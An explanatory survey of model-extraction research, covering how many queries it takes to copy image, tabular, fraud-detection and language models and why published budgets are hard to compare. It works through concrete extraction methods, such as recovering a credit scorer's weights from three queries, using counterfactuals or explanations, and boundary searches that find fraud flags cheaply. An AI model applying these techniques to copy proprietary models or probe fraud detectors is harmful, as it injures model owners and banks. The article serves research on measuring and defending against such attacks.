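# How many queries it takes to copy an image, tabular or language model

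## What counts as a query and what counts as a copy

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers. The copier sends inputs, records the answers, and trains a second model on the pairs, without seeing the original model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) or its training data. Researchers have done this to credit scorers, image classifiers and language models, using anywhere from fewer than a hundred inputs to millions.

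*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models, typically by the query, through interfaces that expose only inputs and outputs. Suppose one such service names the bird in a photograph and charges a tenth of a cent per photograph. For $20, a customer can submit 20,000 photographs, save the names and train a classifier on them, without hiring a bird expert to label the photographs.

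The company's model is the target, the model that someone wants to copy and can reach only through its inputs and outputs. The stranger's classifier is the substitute, a second model built from the target's answers. A query is one input to the target together with the answer it returns. The query budget is the total number of queries used or allowed in building the substitute, here 20,000. Other authors call the target the "victim", "oracle" or "teacher", and the substitute the "surrogate" or "student".

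### Budgets

The number of queries used or allowed can differ from the number needed. The stranger's classifier might have stopped improving after 8,000 photographs, with the other 12,000 adding nothing. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers and separates the number of queries a method needs from the limit set by money, rate limits or the provider's monitoring. The review tabulates only the largest number used in each paper, because the number needed was hard to work out from what the papers reported. A published budget is therefore usually a number of queries that was enough for a given result, though fewer might have been enough. The published figure can also be an undercount. If the stranger has the target label another 2,000 photographs to check the substitute's progress, those are queries too,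 and the review recommends counting them.

For language models, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the query budget, which covers all calls to the target, from the data budget, which is the number of distinct inputs available to the copier. (Distillation is training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, with or without permission.) The bird classifier gives the same photograph the same name every time, so there is little point in submitting it twice. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a poor answer on one call and a good one on the next.

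A copier with 5,000 prompts and 15,000 calls can collect three answers to each prompt, or collect one answer to each easy prompt and use the remaining calls on the hard ones. With only 2,000 calls, it has to choose which prompts to send. Libon and colleagues count prompts and calls as separate budgets because good prompts are costly to produce at scale, and their cost grows differently from the cost of extra calls. To their knowledge, earlier work on extracting language models had used a single budget and assumed one call per prompt.

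Neither budget includes the copier's own computing. Libon and colleagues don't count filtering the answers or training the student, because the provider controls access to the target but not the copier's hardware. This is a sensible way to study what a provider can limit, but a copy made with few queries may still take a lot of computing.

### Three goals

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguished three goals a copier might have, after ruling out a fourth, recovering the target's exact weights. Many neural networks consist of units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling everything that feeds into such a unit and halving the weights that carry its output onward does not change the network's behavior, so a copier cannot use the answers to tell the two versions apart.

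The most demanding remaining goal is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same answer as the target on every possible input, including pictures of static that no customer would submit. Jagielski and colleagues proved that for some specially constructed networks, the number of queries needed to make such a copy grows exponentially with the network's width.

A copier may settle for high agreement, which many papers call fidelity. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which substitute and target give the same answer. For inputs x drawn from a distribution D,

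agreement = E[ 1(substitute(x) = target(x)) ]

where the term inside the expectation is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ. In practice a researcher takes N test inputs, counts the matches and divides by N. The choice of D matters a great deal. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, substitutes agreed with their target on about 93% of ordinary test images and about 60% of images made of random pixels. A functionally equivalent copy scores 100% whatever D is.

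The remaining goal is high task accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of test inputs that the substitute answers correctly, regardless of the target's output. The formula is the same, with the true answer y in place of target(x). Jagielski and colleagues rank this goal as the easiest of the three because the substitute does not have to reproduce the target's mistakes.

The right goal depends on what the copy is for. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) connects accuracy with theft and agreement with reconnaissance. Someone who wants to stop paying for the bird service wants correct names, and would be happy with a substitute better than the original. Someone who plans to craft photographs that fool the service can practise on a substitute only if it makes mistakes on the same photographs as the service.

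Ten photographs are enough to show how much the two scores can differ. Suppose each is of a crow (C) or a duck (D).

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Target | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | C | C |
| Substitute A | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Substitute B | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | C | C | C |

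The target is right on six of the ten photographs. Substitute A is right on all ten, so its task accuracy is 100%, but it matches the target on only six, so its agreement is 60%. Substitute B matches the target on every photograph except number 8, so its agreement is 90%, but it is right on only five, so its accuracy is 50%.

A gap this wide is possible only when the target is inaccurate. If the target has accuracy a and the substitute has accuracy b, both are right, and so agree, on at least a fraction a + b − 1 of the inputs. They disagree wherever exactly one of them is right, so agreement can be at most 1 − |a − b|. For a target at 95% and a substitute at 93%, agreement has to fall between 88% and 98%. Most of a high agreement score can therefore come from both models being good at the task. The evidence that the substitute has picked up the target's peculiarities comes mainly from the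 few inputs the target gets wrong.

Two good answers to the same prompt rarely match word for word, so researchers compare language models by textual similarity instead of agreement. Matching the target's task accuracy and matching its responses remain separate goals under this measure. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six copying methods on one target, the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each method used 1,000 queries and started from the same smaller model. Two of the methods reached nearly equal task accuracy, 61.10% and 61.05% averaged over six tests, but scored 0.337 and 0.073 on similarity to the target's responses, where unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. Liu, Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower-scoring method, Model Leeching, keeping only the answer it parses out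 of each response. Its copy can therefore learn to solve the tasks without learning to write like the target.

### The conditions behind a figure

Any published query budget therefore depends partly on the score that counts as success. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a substitute's accuracy means little unless the target's accuracy is reported with it. An accuracy of 88% is a near-perfect result if the target scores 89%, but a mediocre one if the target scores 97%.

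The content of each answer also matters. The bird service might return a name, a name with a confidence score, the five most likely names with their scores, or a probability for every species it covers. A label from a ten-class model carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while ten probabilities to four decimal places can carry about a hundred bits and show how close the second most likely class was to the first. Oliynyk and colleagues cite several experiments in which probabilities produced better substitutes than labels did. Some services also return an explanation, such as a map of the image regions that influenced the decision, which can help the copier further.

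Language-model interfaces vary even more. A provider may return the probabilities of individual words, the model's reasoning trace (the intermediate text it writes before its final answer), a summary of that trace, or just the final text. Libon and colleagues call the full set of these choices the interface profile. They note that providers change it, and that many have restricted word probabilities, which were widely available early on.

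A query budget also depends on the inputs the copier already holds. Oliynyk and colleagues sort these into four grades, which for the bird service would be photographs like those the company trained on, bird photographs from elsewhere, photographs of anything, and no real photographs. The last case is called data-free extraction, in which the copier generates every input, though some authors also use the term for methods that train the generator on real images.

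The query count leaves out inputs the copier already holds, so their value is easy to underrate. Jagielski and colleagues copied a small image classifier to 88% accuracy with 250 queries, but their copier also had all 50,000 of the target's training images, without the labels. The substitute learned from all of these images, with labels from the target for only one in 200.

The number of queries needed also depends on the model the copier starts from. If the target classifies birds, a substitute that is already a competent image classifier needs the target's answers only to learn the bird labels, while one that starts from random weights must also learn to recognize visual features. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 29 do not mention where the substitute's initial weights came from. With language models, the starting point may account for most of the score. When Liu and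 colleagues varied the budget from 100 queries to 10,000, the accuracy of the substitute trained directly on the target's responses stayed at roughly 61%, so it probably had most of that accuracy before the copying began.

### Queries per training example

Twenty thousand queries would be a lot for copying a model trained on 5,000 photographs but very few for one trained on a billion. Dividing the number of queries by the number of examples in the target's training set corrects for this. If the bird company trained on 100,000 labelled photographs, the stranger used 0.2 queries per training example. A ratio below 1 means the copier needed fewer labels than the owner.

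Oliynyk and colleagues calculated the ratio of queries to training examples for the image studies. Most experiments used up to 50,000 queries, or between 0.01 and 1 per training example. Data-free attacks that used millions of queries had ratios of at least 100. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, a ratio of 100 means five million queries.

Correcting for the size of the training set can reverse the order in which attacks rank by query count. Jagielski and colleagues used 250 queries in one experiment, or 0.005 per training example. In another, they put about 1.3 million queries to a classifier trained on a billion photographs, or 0.0013 per example. The second attack used far more queries in total but fewer per training example. This ratio isn't enough to judge which attack was better, because the two experiments had different targets and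 produced substitutes of different quality.

Dividing the number of queries by the number of training examples also works poorly for language models. Their training text does not split naturally into examples, and the owners of commercial models often do not publish how much text they used. Another option is to divide by the number of weights in the target, but this has the same problem when the owner keeps that number private.

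### How much one query can hold

In a CIFAR-10 study, a query is a 32-by-32-pixel picture, and the answer is at most ten probabilities. In a study of language models, the query may be a question answered in a paragraph, or a long document answered with several pages of reasoning. *BRIDGE* (2025), a method for training small models from a limited number of calls to a large one, sets its budget in calls rather than tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text. It gives three reasons: providers limit requests as well as tokens, choosing a fixed number of prompts is a well-studied problem, and a count of calls does not depend on how a particular model splits up words. These are good reasons within one study, where the prompts are similar, but much weaker ones across studies.

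The number of calls and the amount of text can vary independently. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025), 6,000 tokens of reasoning can come from one call or from three calls of 2,000 tokens each, so someone who collected that text to copy the model would report either one query or three.

The gap is wider for agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, running programs or using other tools and reading the results. Each step is normally a new call to the model that includes much of the earlier history. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) prices an agent's attempt at a task by adding up the tokens from every call. Its October 2025 prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those rates, a short question of 500 tokens with a 200-token reply costs less than half a cent. An agent step that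 reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs 18 cents, so a session of thirty such steps costs $5.40, or 1,200 times as much as the short question. One person could count that session as a single query and another could count it as thirty.

Companies that report on copying usually count exchanges. An exchange ordinarily means one prompt and its response, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) does not define the word. It reports over 16 million exchanges in campaigns aimed largely at coding and tool use. These could be mostly short questions or mostly individual steps in long agent sessions, which would produce very different amounts of text.

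Even in image classification, where a query is nearly always one picture, few results can be compared directly. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted their 47 papers by the copier's data, the form of the answers and whether the substitute and target shared an architecture. This gave 24 combinations, none with more than 11 papers. They consider a comparison fair only within a combination, so a query budget can't be compared with another unless these conditions are reported. Their scheme leaves out the starting weights because too few authors had reported them.

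## Copying credit and income scorers

Banks often score applicants with linear models such as logistic regression, partly because, as Otto, Kurtz and colleagues note in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026), regulation favors models that people can interpret. These are also the models for which the number of queries needed follows from school algebra. A logistic regression multiplies each of the applicant's features by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability p. Turned round, the formula is

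log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

where x is the list of d features, w the list of d weights and b the constant. The left-hand side is the log-odds. A copier who receives p can calculate it, so every query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 independent equations fix them all.

Suppose a lender's model uses two features, an applicant's income and debt in units of $10,000, and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. The copier makes up three applicants.

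| Income | Debt | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5000 | 0 | 2w₁ + b = 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1 | 4w₁ + b = 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5000 | 0 | 4w₁ + w₂ + b = 0 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ = 0.5, so b = −1, and the third equation then gives w₂ = −1. The copier can now score anyone without asking the lender. An applicant with an income of $60,000 and a debt of $30,000 has log-odds of 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, or a 27% chance of repaying. The three applicants must differ in the right ways, though. If none had any debt, w₂ would remain unknown.

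*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that this worked on the commercial prediction services of the time, and most later work on copying tabular models builds on it. One of its test cases was Adult, a set of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Adult has 108 features once each category, such as each occupation, becomes its own yes-or-no column, so fully copying a model trained on it takes 109 queries. Across all the paper's two-class datasets, copying took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same answer as the target on every input tested, real or random, and their probabilities differed from the target's by less than a billionth.

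The formula does not include the size of the training set. The Adult model was trained on more than 30,000 records, so 109 queries is about 0.003 queries per training record. With ten times as many records, the ratio would be ten times smaller.

With more than two classes, there is a set of weights for each class. A model that sorts the Adult records into five racial categories has 530 unknowns, but each answer now contains five probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues reached 99.96% agreement with 265 queries and 100% with 530. Knowing the type of model helped a lot here. When they fitted a neural network to the same target's answers, they got 99.5% agreement from 5,300 queries. Neural networks were also harder targets: one with 2,225 weights took 11,125 queries to copy to 99.96% agreement. (Recovering a network's weights exactly requires other methods.)

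Hidden preprocessing can increase the number of queries needed. Tramèr and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset in their own account on Amazon's service, then copied it through the prediction interface. By default, Amazon sorted numeric features into bins before applying the weights, so they first had to search for the bin edges. The whole process took 1,485 queries, which cost 15 cents, and the copy matched the target on every input tested.

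### Rounded scores and bare decisions

Rounding does little harm in the middle of the scale. If the lender reports 0.73 instead of 0.7311, the estimate of w₁ changes from 0.5 to 0.497. Rounding matters more near 0 and 1. An applicant with an income of $140,000 and no debt has a repayment probability of 0.9975, which rounds to 1.00. The log-odds of 1.00 are infinite, so the copier can't use that answer as an equation. The copier also needs extra queries to average out the smaller rounding errors in the other answers.

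Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on the models with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the copies. Rounding to two or three made them worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

A label-only answer reveals only which side of the line the applicant is on. To find one point on that line, the copier might start with a debt-free applicant with no income, whom the model rejects, and another with an income of $100,000, whom it accepts. The copier then tries $50,000 and keeps halving the gap. Ten of these queries locate that single point to within about $100. Even if the copier finds the whole line exactly, labels can't reveal the scale of the weights, as probabilities can, because doubling w and b changes every probability except 0.5 but leaves every decision the same.

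When their two-class models returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average with Lowd and Meek's 2005 search method, 50 times as many as with probabilities. Training a substitute, querying the inputs it was least sure about, and retraining it took 827 queries on average to reach over 99% agreement with the original model. For models with several classes, removing the probabilities raised the average from 260 queries to 26,000.

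### Decision trees

A decision tree scores an applicant through a series of questions, such as whether income exceeds $40,000, and gives everyone who reaches the same endpoint, or leaf, the same score. The score jumps at each threshold and is flat in between, so a copier can't recover the tree by solving equations. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the confidence score to identify the leaf. If an applicant with an income of $50,000 gets a score of 0.8125, the copier varies the income alone and finds, by repeatedly halving the search range, that the score changes at $40,000 and $60,000, which are two of the tree's thresholds. The copier does the same for every other feature, and each new score reveals another leaf to explore.

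The study's main commercial target was BigML, a prediction service that accepted forms with blank fields. When a form reached a question about a blank field in a decision tree, the service returned the score for that point. A copier could therefore start with an empty form, fill in one field at a time, and learn the tree's questions from the top down. The table covers five of the study's eight public BigML trees, with agreement measured on test records.

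| Tree | Leaves | Distinct scores | Queries, complete forms | Agreement | Queries, blanks allowed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (loan risk) | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
| Survey of happiness | 159 | 113 | 7,434 | 99.98% | 2,752 | 100% |
| Steak preferences | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 4,013 | 100% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% | 21,808 | 99.70% |
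| US tax records | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |

The loan-risk tree is tiny, but copying it took ten times as many queries as copying the Adult logistic regression. The number of queries needed to copy a tree depends on how many leaves it has, and for numeric features it grows with the square of the number of leaves in the worst case. The attack did worse on trees in which many leaves share a score, because the search misses a threshold when the leaves on both sides have the same score. Rounding makes more leaves share a score, and rounding to three or four decimal places severely damaged the attack on most of the classification trees. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to copy trees from labels alone.

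### Counterfactual explanations

A lender that turns someone down may have to say why. One way is to include a counterfactual explanation, a nearby input that would have changed the decision. In the two-feature example, an applicant with an income of $30,000 and a debt of $30,000 is rejected. The nearest point on the boundary, measured in a straight line, is an income of $40,000 and a debt of $10,000. The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, so the change of +$10,000 in income and −$20,000 in debt has the same direction as the weights, 0.5 and −1. That direction and one point on the boundary are enough for the copier to draw the whole boundary after a single query.

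Otto and colleagues proved that one counterfactual is enough to copy a linear model with any number of features, as long as the distance measure is smooth, as straight-line distance is. The copier also needs one ordinary label to tell which side of the boundary is which. If the service instead minimizes the sum of the changes, the nearest counterfactual may change only one feature. Here it would tell the applicant to cut the debt to $5,000 and leave income alone, which reveals much less about the weight on income. In that case Otto and colleagues' method takes d + 1 counterfactuals, the same number as with exact probabilities. Some services give "robust" counterfactuals, which stay valid if the applicant's details change slightly. These double the count because each needs an ordinary query as well. All of these results assume that features can take any numerical value and that the service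 always finds the true nearest point, so they apply poorly to a form with many categorical fields.

Most experiments with counterfactuals have used nonlinear targets. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, copied three small neural networks. One predicted income on Adult, another whether people in COMPAS, a Florida criminal-records dataset, would reoffend, and the third whether Taiwanese credit card customers would default. The copier held real records from the same source as the training data, sent some of them to the target, and trained a substitute on the records and the counterfactuals. For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues also trained a substitute on the target's predictions for every record the copier held, without counterfactuals.

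| Target | 100 queries | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 89.0% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 81.3% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 89.1% | 90.1% | 92.9% | 93.4% | 85.0% (1,192 queries) |
| Default Credit | 96.9% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 98.0% | 88.5% (4,948 queries) |

The percentages show how often the substitute agreed with the target when the copier did not know the target's architecture. Taken at face value, 100 queries with counterfactuals produced higher agreement than 8,059 without. Each counterfactual is a second labelled example, close to the first but with the opposite decision. These pairs help to locate the decision boundary and give the substitute equal numbers of both classes to learn from.

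The true saving is probably smaller than the table suggests. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, and about 78% of the customers in Default Credit did not default. The substitutes trained without explanations had task accuracies of 76.06% and 77.86%, which is what a model would score by giving everyone the more common answer. If they learned to do little else, better training could have improved them a great deal without any more queries. The COMPAS comparison also looks unstable, because the figure without explanations dropped from 85.0% to 71.4% when the substitute shared the target's architecture. The copier also sends each record to both the prediction interface and the explanation interface, so a provider that charged for these separately would bill 1,000 queries as 2,000.

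Having real records helped the copier a lot. Agreement was 93.5% with 1,000 made-up records that followed the distribution of each Adult column separately, and 84.6% with 1,000 completely random ones.

### Exact copies of trees and forests

None of these substitutes is guaranteed to match the original model on inputs outside the test set. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, used counterfactuals to make functionally equivalent copies of decision trees and of random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Tramèr and colleagues had not tested forests but suspected that they would be harder to copy. Khouna and colleagues could copy them because every tree in a forest divides the inputs by thresholds on single features, so one large enough tree can reproduce the whole forest.

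The method starts with the full range of possible applicants and queries the one in the middle. The service returns a counterfactual, which is the nearest applicant who gets a different decision. Suppose that applicant differs only in having a debt of $40,000. The copier splits the range at that debt and repeats the process in each half, asking only for counterfactuals inside that half. Eventually the service reports that a region contains no counterfactual, which means everyone in it gets the same decision, and the copier can label it. Once every region has a label, the copy is correct for all possible inputs, so the copier doesn't need a test set to check it.

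The number of queries depends on how many thresholds there are. If feature i has sᵢ thresholds, they cut the space into at most (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_m + 1) boxes. Splitting down to the boxes two parts at a time produces one region fewer than that along the way, and each region and each box costs one counterfactual query, so

queries ≤ 2(s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_m + 1) − 1

Copying a model that uses two features, with three thresholds per feature, takes at most 31 queries, but with ten such features it could take more than two million. Khouna and colleagues proved that no other method that repeatedly divides the input space can give a better worst-case guarantee, relative to the queries needed by a copier that already knows the model. Real trees rarely divide the space into every possible box, and in tests on Adult and COMPAS the method needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues'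 search. For forests trained on COMPAS, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes because many of the trees were redundant.

The guarantee requires the service to find the nearest counterfactual every time, restrict its search to whatever box the copier specifies, and be right whenever it reports that none exists. Khouna and colleagues obtained such answers from an optimization program. A real lender might let applicants rule out changes to their age, but that is much less control than setting a range for every feature. The comparison with Tramèr and colleagues' search also involves different kinds of answers, since that search uses confidence scores and no counterfactuals.

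### Feature rankings and bin edges

Other explanations, including the widely used SHAP and LIME, list the features that mattered most. SHAP gives each feature a positive or negative number for its contribution to the applicant's score. LIME fits a simple model to the target's scores for inputs similar to the applicant's. By default it first divides each numeric feature into four bins at the quartiles, so it might report that an income between $28,000 and $41,000 lowered the score.

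*AUTOLYCUS* (Öksüz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) used these explanations to choose queries. The copier starts with a few real records, gets an explanation for each, changes the features that rank highest, and submits the altered records as new queries. With LIME, the copier can also use the bin edges to choose which values to try. The attack copied models well with few queries, which supported the view that explanations reduce the number of queries needed. But it combined a ranking, bin edges and a search procedure, so its success didn't show which of them was responsible.

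In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the parts separately. They used six datasets (Adult, crops, handwritten digits, breast tumors, nursery-school applications and mushrooms) and five types of model (logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbors, decision trees and random forests), for 30 combinations. The budget was 1,000 queries, or 100 for the small tumor dataset. They retrained each target on ten different splits of the data and averaged the results.

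They first replaced the ranking with a random choice of features, which made little difference on average. Compared with the random choice, the SHAP ranking changed agreement by −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35) and the LIME ranking by −0.64 (−2.53 to +1.18). Individual results varied in both directions. On the mushroom data, the SHAP ranking raised agreement by 9.8 points when the target was a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 when the target was a logistic regression.

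The bin edges did help, by 6.7 points on average and by 41 for logistic regression on the crop data. However, the edges are quartiles of the data the provider used to set up LIME and don't depend on the model, so a copier with similar data can compute them. Magara and colleagues tested this in the 12 combinations where the edges had clearly helped. The provider's edges were 0.7 points worse on average than the copier's own, a difference that could easily be chance. For the crop model, one record from each of the 17 classes gave almost the entire benefit. The copier's edges did worse than the provider's, by 5.4 points on average, only when the copier had no records from more than half of the classes.

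CUTPURSE, the attack built from these findings, requests no explanations. It uses its own bin edges, adds some more varied inputs, and searches between pairs of records that get different answers to find points near the decision boundary.

| What the copier used | Average of all 30 | Crops, logistic regression | Adult, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, no bin edges | 68.8% | 38.9% | 81.6% |
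| Provider's ranking | 69.6% | 39.5% | 81.3% |
| Provider's ranking and bin edges (AUTOLYCUS) | 76.3% | 80.4% | 79.5% |
| Random features, home-made bin edges | 76.8% | 82.3% | 85.1% |
| CUTPURSE | 80.1% | 91.6% | 86.4% |

On the four datasets with numeric features, CUTPURSE beat AUTOLYCUS by 7.0 points, and by 16.3 when the provider withheld the bin edges. On the two datasets with only categorical features, it did 2.5 points worse. It can also do worse at 100 queries, because the extra searching uses so many of them.

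Adult is the only one of the six datasets that resembles credit scoring. The provider's bin edges made little difference there, changing agreement by between −1.8 and +2.6 points depending on the model. Only three of the 11 features in this version of Adult are numeric.

These budgets are not minimums. The service in this study returned probabilities, so if the Adult logistic regression had one weight for each of the 11 features, 12 well-chosen queries would have given an exact copy by algebra. CUTPURSE used up to 1,000 queries and reached 86.4%, but the same procedure works for several types of model, including those with no equations to solve.

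Magara and colleagues assume that the copier has a few real records of the right kind, receives probabilities, and trains a substitute of the same type as the target. They limit their conclusions to the default versions of LIME and SHAP. Within those limits, their result is evidence that hiding LIME's bin edges doesn't protect a model. It doesn't show that explanations are harmless in general. A counterfactual reveals where the target's decision changes, which a copier can't work out from data alone. SHAP values can also reveal more than the feature ranking based on them. For a linear model, if SHAP explains the log-odds and treats the features as independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Two explained queries that differ in every feature would then reveal every weight.

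### Copying without real records

*TabKD* (Pereira, Khadka and Lei, 2026) addresses a copier who has no real records. Random applicants work poorly in their place because many decisions depend on combinations, such as being over 50 and having little debt, that random inputs may seldom hit. TabKD divides each feature into eight bins, placed where the target's answers change, and trains a generator to evenly cover every pairing of bins from two different features. The Default Credit data has 23 features, which gives 253 pairs of features with 64 bin pairings each, or 16,192 in total. The generator also favors inputs on which the substitute's answers still differ from the target's.

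Pereira and colleagues compared TabKD with five earlier methods, each limited to 9,600 queries. These included Tramèr and colleagues' attack, two methods that use counterfactuals, and TabExtractor, a 2025 method that also generates its own inputs. The table shows agreement for the two financial datasets.

| Target | Adult: TabKD | Adult: best earlier method | Default Credit: TabKD | Default Credit: best earlier method |
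|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 91.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 90.9% |
| XGBoost (many small trees added together) | 81.1% | 78.6% | 88.0% | 85.8% |
| Random forest | 84.4% | 69.1% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| TabTransformer (a larger neural network) | 86.1% | 85.0% | 87.1% | 81.4% |

TabKD may have had a larger query budget than the other methods. Pereira and colleagues give no query total for it, but its training schedule has 630 steps with 128 inputs each. If most of those inputs were new, the total would be around 80,000 queries, about eight times the other methods' budget.

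Results for the earlier methods also vary between studies. Aïvodji and colleagues' counterfactual method reached only 62.5% on the Adult neural network in this comparison, although they had reported 84.6% with random inputs and about a tenth of the queries. The two studies used different targets and substitutes.

The Default Credit figures need caution because, in Aïvodji and colleagues' experiment, a substitute that may have been predicting "no default" for nearly everyone still agreed with the target 88.5% of the time. If the targets here predict default about as rarely as that one did, the three TabKD results between 87% and 88% could be very weak evidence of copying, and only the neural network's 97.0% is good evidence.

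## Copying fraud detectors

No academic study seems to give a query count for copying a payment or banking fraud detector, although such counts are easy to find for credit and income data. The available numbers come from security guides. Dreadnode's *Extraction*, a guide to the company's attack-testing software, reports a demonstration in which a few hundred queries produced a substitute that agreed with a fraud classifier about 94% of the time, but it doesn't describe the dataset or give the share of fraud in it. Balsamo, in *How 10,000 API Queries Can Clone Your $3M AI Model*, says that 10,000 queries costing under $50 can copy a detector trained on 50 million transactions. Balsamo credits unnamed researchers and cites no paper. That figure and the 1,000 to 10,000 queries Balsamo calls typical are estimates, not experimental results. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates copying in general as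 low to moderate in difficulty and gives no count for fraud models.

Researchers have built substitutes for fraud detectors, but mostly without querying the target, because they were studying how fraud gets past a detector. Carminati, Santini and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), trained substitutes on bank transfers that the attacker already had, then used them to pick fraudulent transfers the bank would probably miss. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), assumed that the attacker held the target's training data. *FRAUDability* (2023), a method for finding the bank customers who are easiest to defraud, also trains its substitute on the attacker's own data. Building such a substitute takes no queries, and researchers usually score the attack by the share of frauds that get through. Oliynyk and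 colleagues found that many papers on attacks that use substitutes likewise test whether the attack works on the target but not how good the copy is.

### Rare frauds and high agreement

A widely used public dataset covers European card payments over two days in 2013. Of its 284,807 transactions, 492 (0.17%) were frauds. At that rate, 10,000 transactions contain about 17 frauds.

*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained two detectors on this data and tested them on 56,962 transactions. The random forest flagged about 100, nearly all of them real frauds. The logistic regression caught 92% of the frauds, but only 17% of its flags were correct, which implies about 530 flags. A substitute that always answers "not fraud" would be useless, but it would agree with the random forest 99.8% of the time and with the logistic regression about 99.1% of the time.

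This makes Dreadnode's 94% hard to interpret. Either fraud was far more common in the demonstration than in card payments, or the copy agreed with the target less often than a model that never flags anything would have.

Recall on flagged transactions, the share of the target's flags that the substitute also raises, is a better test than agreement. It should be reported with precision, the share of the substitute's flags that the target also raised, because a substitute that flags everything has perfect recall but low precision. Carminati and colleagues set their detectors to flag 1% of transactions, roughly what a bank's staff can inspect. Such a target raises 100 flags on 10,000 transactions, and very different substitutes can agree with it on the same share of transactions.

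| Substitute | Flags raised | Shared with target | Agreement | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0% | none |
| A | 100 | 50 | 99.0% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 190 | 95 | 99.0% | 95% | 50% |
| Flags everything | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 100% | 1% |

Task accuracy has the same weakness. Carminati and colleagues tested Banksealer, a detector their partner bank used, with the bank's own settings. It was 98.4% accurate but caught only 11.5% of the frauds. Since about 1% of the transactions were fraudulent, a model that never flagged anything would have been about 99% accurate.

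Measuring recall precisely takes a lot of data. If a test contains 17 flagged transactions and the substitute catches about 80% of them, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 250 flagged transactions. If the target flags transactions at the rate of fraud in the card data, the test would also contain about 145,000 ordinary ones. A copier who had to query the target for all of them could easily use more queries to test the substitute than to train it.

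Flags may also be harder to copy than other answers. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tried 180 attack configurations on each of three image classifiers and found that substitutes reproduced the target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. About five in six flags from Fok and colleagues' logistic regression were mistakes. If the same pattern holds for fraud detectors, a substitute will copy flags least accurately, and its flags are all that distinguish it from a model that never flags anything.

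Even on more balanced data, a single agreement score can miss large differences between substitutes. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) found that substitutes with similar agreement could differ considerably in other ways, including how fairly they treated different groups. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries. For a fraud detector, it would be more useful to plot recall and precision on flags.

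### Searching near the decision boundary

The rarity of fraud also raises the number of queries needed to train a copy. If the target flags 0.17% of ordinary transactions, a copier has to submit about 58,000 of them to see 100 flags.

Searching near the decision boundary can take far fewer queries. The copier first sends random transactions until one is flagged, which takes about 580 queries on average. The copier can then run the same halving search as on a credit scorer, between the flagged transaction and an accepted one. If each search takes eight queries and half the answers are flags, 25 searches produce 100 flags from 200 queries. The total is about 780 queries, compared with 58,000 using random transactions alone.

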